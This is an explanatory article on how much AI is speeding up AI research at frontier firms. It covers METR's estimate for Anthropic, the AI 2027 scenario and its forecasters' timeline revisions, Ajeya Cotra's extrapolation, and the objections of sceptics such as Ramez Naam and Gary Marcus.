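Neither company has published an estimate of how much these pauses slowed its progress. If a firm working at twice its old pace stopped completely for two weeks, it would lose four weeks of progress at the old rate, and its acceleration factor for the year would fall from 2 to about 1.9. OpenAI's August restrictions probably slowed it less than a complete stop would have, because its researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. The shelved release may have made the public wait about a month longer for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. A month of progress is roughly one point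 on Epoch's index, which is too little to detect.

A firm that is four months ahead of a rival moving at the same pace can pause for four months before the rival catches up. A longer pause would put it behind, and most recent leads have been shorter than four months. But a leader that slows down may also slow the firms that learn from it. Second Thoughts suggests that progress in China might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. In the example where half the leader's extra gain leaks, six of the rival's 18 months of progress come from the leader. If the leader went back to its old pace, the rival would make only 12 months of progress in the same time.

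Many people in the industry want everyone to slow down together. In July, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, but Sam Altman had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote.

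By early December, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing the frontier, with five elements he wants in AI legislation. OpenAI had also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes both steps in *AI #197*. These commitments let outsiders see more, but they don't set a maximum speed for AI progress.

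A limit on speed would need a measure that companies couldn't easily get around. OpenAI has proposed using the error its models make when they predict unseen text, and has asked other companies to publish the same figure for their models. But that error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so an agreement based on it alone would have missed nearly all the progress between them.

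## Forecasts and scenarios of a firm's acceleration

METR's estimate that Anthropic now moves at about twice its old pace let forecasters check their predictions. The best-known group had expected a much smaller speedup by this date, and within a week its members had moved their predicted dates earlier by a year or more. Others thought one heavily redacted study was too little evidence.

### The fictional company in AI 2027

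In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company trains a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each one to build the next. Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his co-authors knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

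AI 2027 expresses OpenBrain's speed as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in three weeks without AI. The multiplier excludes progress from extra computing power, which the scenario assumes supplies about half of the total. The last column converts each multiplier into an overall acceleration factor on that assumption.

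| Model | Date in the scenario | Speed of software progress | Overall acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5× | 1.25 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3× | 2 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4× | 2.5 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50× | 25.5 |

In *AI 2027*, the fictional firm OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. This speeds up research only fourfold, because coding is only part of research and experiments need chips. The multiplier rises to 50 when Agent-4 surpasses the best humans at research. Agent-5 follows in November 2027. One copy exceeds the best human genius at AI research by twice as much as that genius exceeds a typical scientist at a leading company, according to a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*.

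The scenario's explosive acceleration therefore depends much more on AI acquiring research taste than on AI writing code. Until then, OpenBrain's overall pace is at most 2.5 times its old pace, which is within the range METR gives for Anthropic today.

The story was not its authors' central forecast. Lifland's median date for an AI that codes better than any person was 2030, while their model gave December 2028, as he recalls in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

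### Later, then sooner

The group, now called the AI Futures Project, first moved its forecasts back. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a Guardian article, gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

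*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published three months after the model, brought the forecasts forward again. Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. Lowering that requirement also shortens the forecast, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

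By August they preferred another method, because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They estimated how much AI speeds up coding and assumed that the gain above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. At that rate, reaching the milestone takes 21 months, or until about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Lifland and colleagues derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, it takes 15 months, or until November 2027. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how useful AI is today. Kokotajlo also considered a lower bound of 1.04 for the present uplift, based on METR's trial with programmers, and starting there pushes the date to the spring of 2030.

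In the same update they graded *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. They had correctly expected companies to automate coding first, but wrongly expected China's government to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, so part of the shortfall existed from the start.

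### The forecasts after METR's assessment

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

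Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would come before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues start from an acceleration factor of 1.7 due to AI alone. METR's benchmark estimate leads to the same number, because if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues say this puts Anthropic five months ahead of OpenBrain. The table above suggests a lead of two or three months, since OpenBrain reaches that pace around January 2027. The comparison therefore depends on how one converts software speed into overall pace.

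They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that show a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

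Todd had reached similar dates by extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they use much of the same information from one company. If Anthropic's staff overestimate AI, or its benchmark scores overstate its progress, several of the dates will be wrong at once.

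The last method also takes METR's estimate as given. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had assigned less than 4% to a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose 4% was a fair starting point, and an audit like METR's would report a doubling 90% of the time if the factor really was that high and 15% of the time if it wasn't. The chance of a factor that high would then rise from 4% to 20%, a large increase but still far from certainty. The model itself could be wrong, and the forecasters do look for faults in it, but in that case its remaining runs are a weak guide to what happens next. When they also required the model to show a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, its dates moved later.

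Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence sooner than most people do, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own acceleration.

### Smaller expectations for 2026

Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's figure of 2 for Anthropic. But METR's figure includes every cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so the part driven by AI is a closer comparison for Greenblatt's forecast.

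In a private estimate cited by Lifland and colleagues, Greenblatt put the uplift to research labour at a factor of 1.7. Under his rule of thumb, that makes software research 1.34 times as fast and overall progress about 1.17 times as fast, near the bottom of his forecast range. So his forecast seems to concern overall progress, and a factor of 1.7 would be far above it. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24, and Greenblatt's forecast would have been right.

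In February 2026, Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, described a wider range of outcomes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He started from Dario Amodei's statement that a company's researchers make training about four times as efficient each year, and asked what automation might do to that figure. Efficiency gains multiply, so going from fourfold to eightfold a year means three doublings a year instead of two, which is 1.5 times the pace rather than double.

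| Efficiency gain per year | Speed of software progress | Overall factor, if software is half of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8× | 1.13× | 1.07 |
| 8× | 1.5× | 1.25 |
| 40× | 2.7× | 1.8 |

Ball thought the 40-fold case unlikely because people had probably already been finding most of the worthwhile gains. Yet METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is close to that case. Ball correctly predicted that progress would be faster in 2026 than in earlier years, a forecast he called conservative, though he also expected huge new data centres to contribute.

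### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra goes further than the 2x estimate. She reasons that if AI already lets Anthropic's researchers do in a month what used to take them most of a year, better models should speed them up more, and the faster research should produce still better models sooner. A naive extrapolation of this process reaches superintelligence within a year. She has a good record on shorter-range questions, having come third among more than 400 participants in a 2025 AI forecasting survey, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

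The argument depends on the acceleration compounding. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each year's worth then doubles the pace again, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks, so any number of them would fit within 12 months. If each year's worth raises the pace by only 10%, the company makes about 2.1 years' worth of progress in 12 months, compared with 2 if the pace stopped rising.

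METR's evidence shows a firm at the start of one of these paths, but not which path. The redacted material may help identify it, but Cotra hasn't seen that material.

The first path also requires ever shorter development cycles. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, examines how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Growth can approach infinity by a finite date only if that time rapidly shrinks towards zero, though it can be faster than exponential without this. But a company that needs about three months to train a new leading model can't keep doubling its pace every few weeks unless it finds a much quicker way to put its discoveries to use.

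Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive and thinks the uplift behind it could be much smaller or larger than tenfold. She also says the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that AI would transform the economy gradually before any final leap. He now thinks there is a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Mother Jones calls this view an outlier and reports that even most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

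### Why sceptics expect a slower firm

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, rejected *AI 2027* within a month of its publication. In *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, Lee (2025) predicted that there would be no fast takeoff in 2027, which nobody can check yet. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has long criticized language models as unreliable, called the scenario a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, argues that AI would need many more practical skills to handle the complexity of the real world. That objection applies more strongly to the scenario's robot factories than to a company's research on software.

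In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only about 1.7, though they thought their estimate of AI's help was probably too high.

Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. The company's models completed only 86% of tasks without help even when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. From January to July, the length of task they completed 80% of the time was about 15 minutes. Naam compared this with the roughly four hours he inferred for GPT-5.6 Sol from its benchmark scores, which is 16 times as long, and the 11 hours *AI 2027* had forecast for July 2026, which is 44 times as long. He acknowledges that the tasks aren't comparable.

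This is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a measure of unaided research. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because AI can save a researcher hours on a task it can't finish alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speedup comes from this kind of help. Anthropic's automation figures are consistent with this. Naam notes that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

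In October, Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents gets a firm through many separate problems faster but only slightly raises the difficulty of the problems they can solve, and that even that gain may stop. If he is right, a model that counts a million copies as a million researchers would greatly overstate a firm's progress. Naam concedes that few experiments have tested this and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

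### Money, computing power and the sceptics' replies

David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves rather than their employers, were among the sceptics who doubted the result and answered METR directly. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the sceptics complained of a lack of rigour, due largely to the redactions, or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

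Spending on training can't easily explain a doubled pace by itself. If each tripling of training compute adds about seven index points, a firm that relied on training compute alone would need nine times as much to gain 14 points in a year, and 81 times as much to gain 28. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The objection is stronger if it concerns the chips used for experiments, or whether Anthropic can keep paying for this growth.

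Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think cost will matter increasingly. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from AI's recent success in mathematics. He argues that AI research also has answers a computer can check, so AI should overtake the best human researchers as quickly as it did in other such fields. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. Under Cotra's simple assumptions, 50 times as much labour with no extra experiment compute makes software progress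 seven times as fast and overall progress four times as fast. But the agents that failed on unpublished NeurIPS questions had plenty of time and money left, so checkable answers evidently don't make all AI research as easy for AI as competition mathematics.

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks people make too much of this dispute, because AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the current steady rate. Linch, who is much more worried, makes a similar point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026). Hees that the doubling reported by METR could be a one-time jump, but that AI might still surpass people at everything as early as 2028 or 2029.
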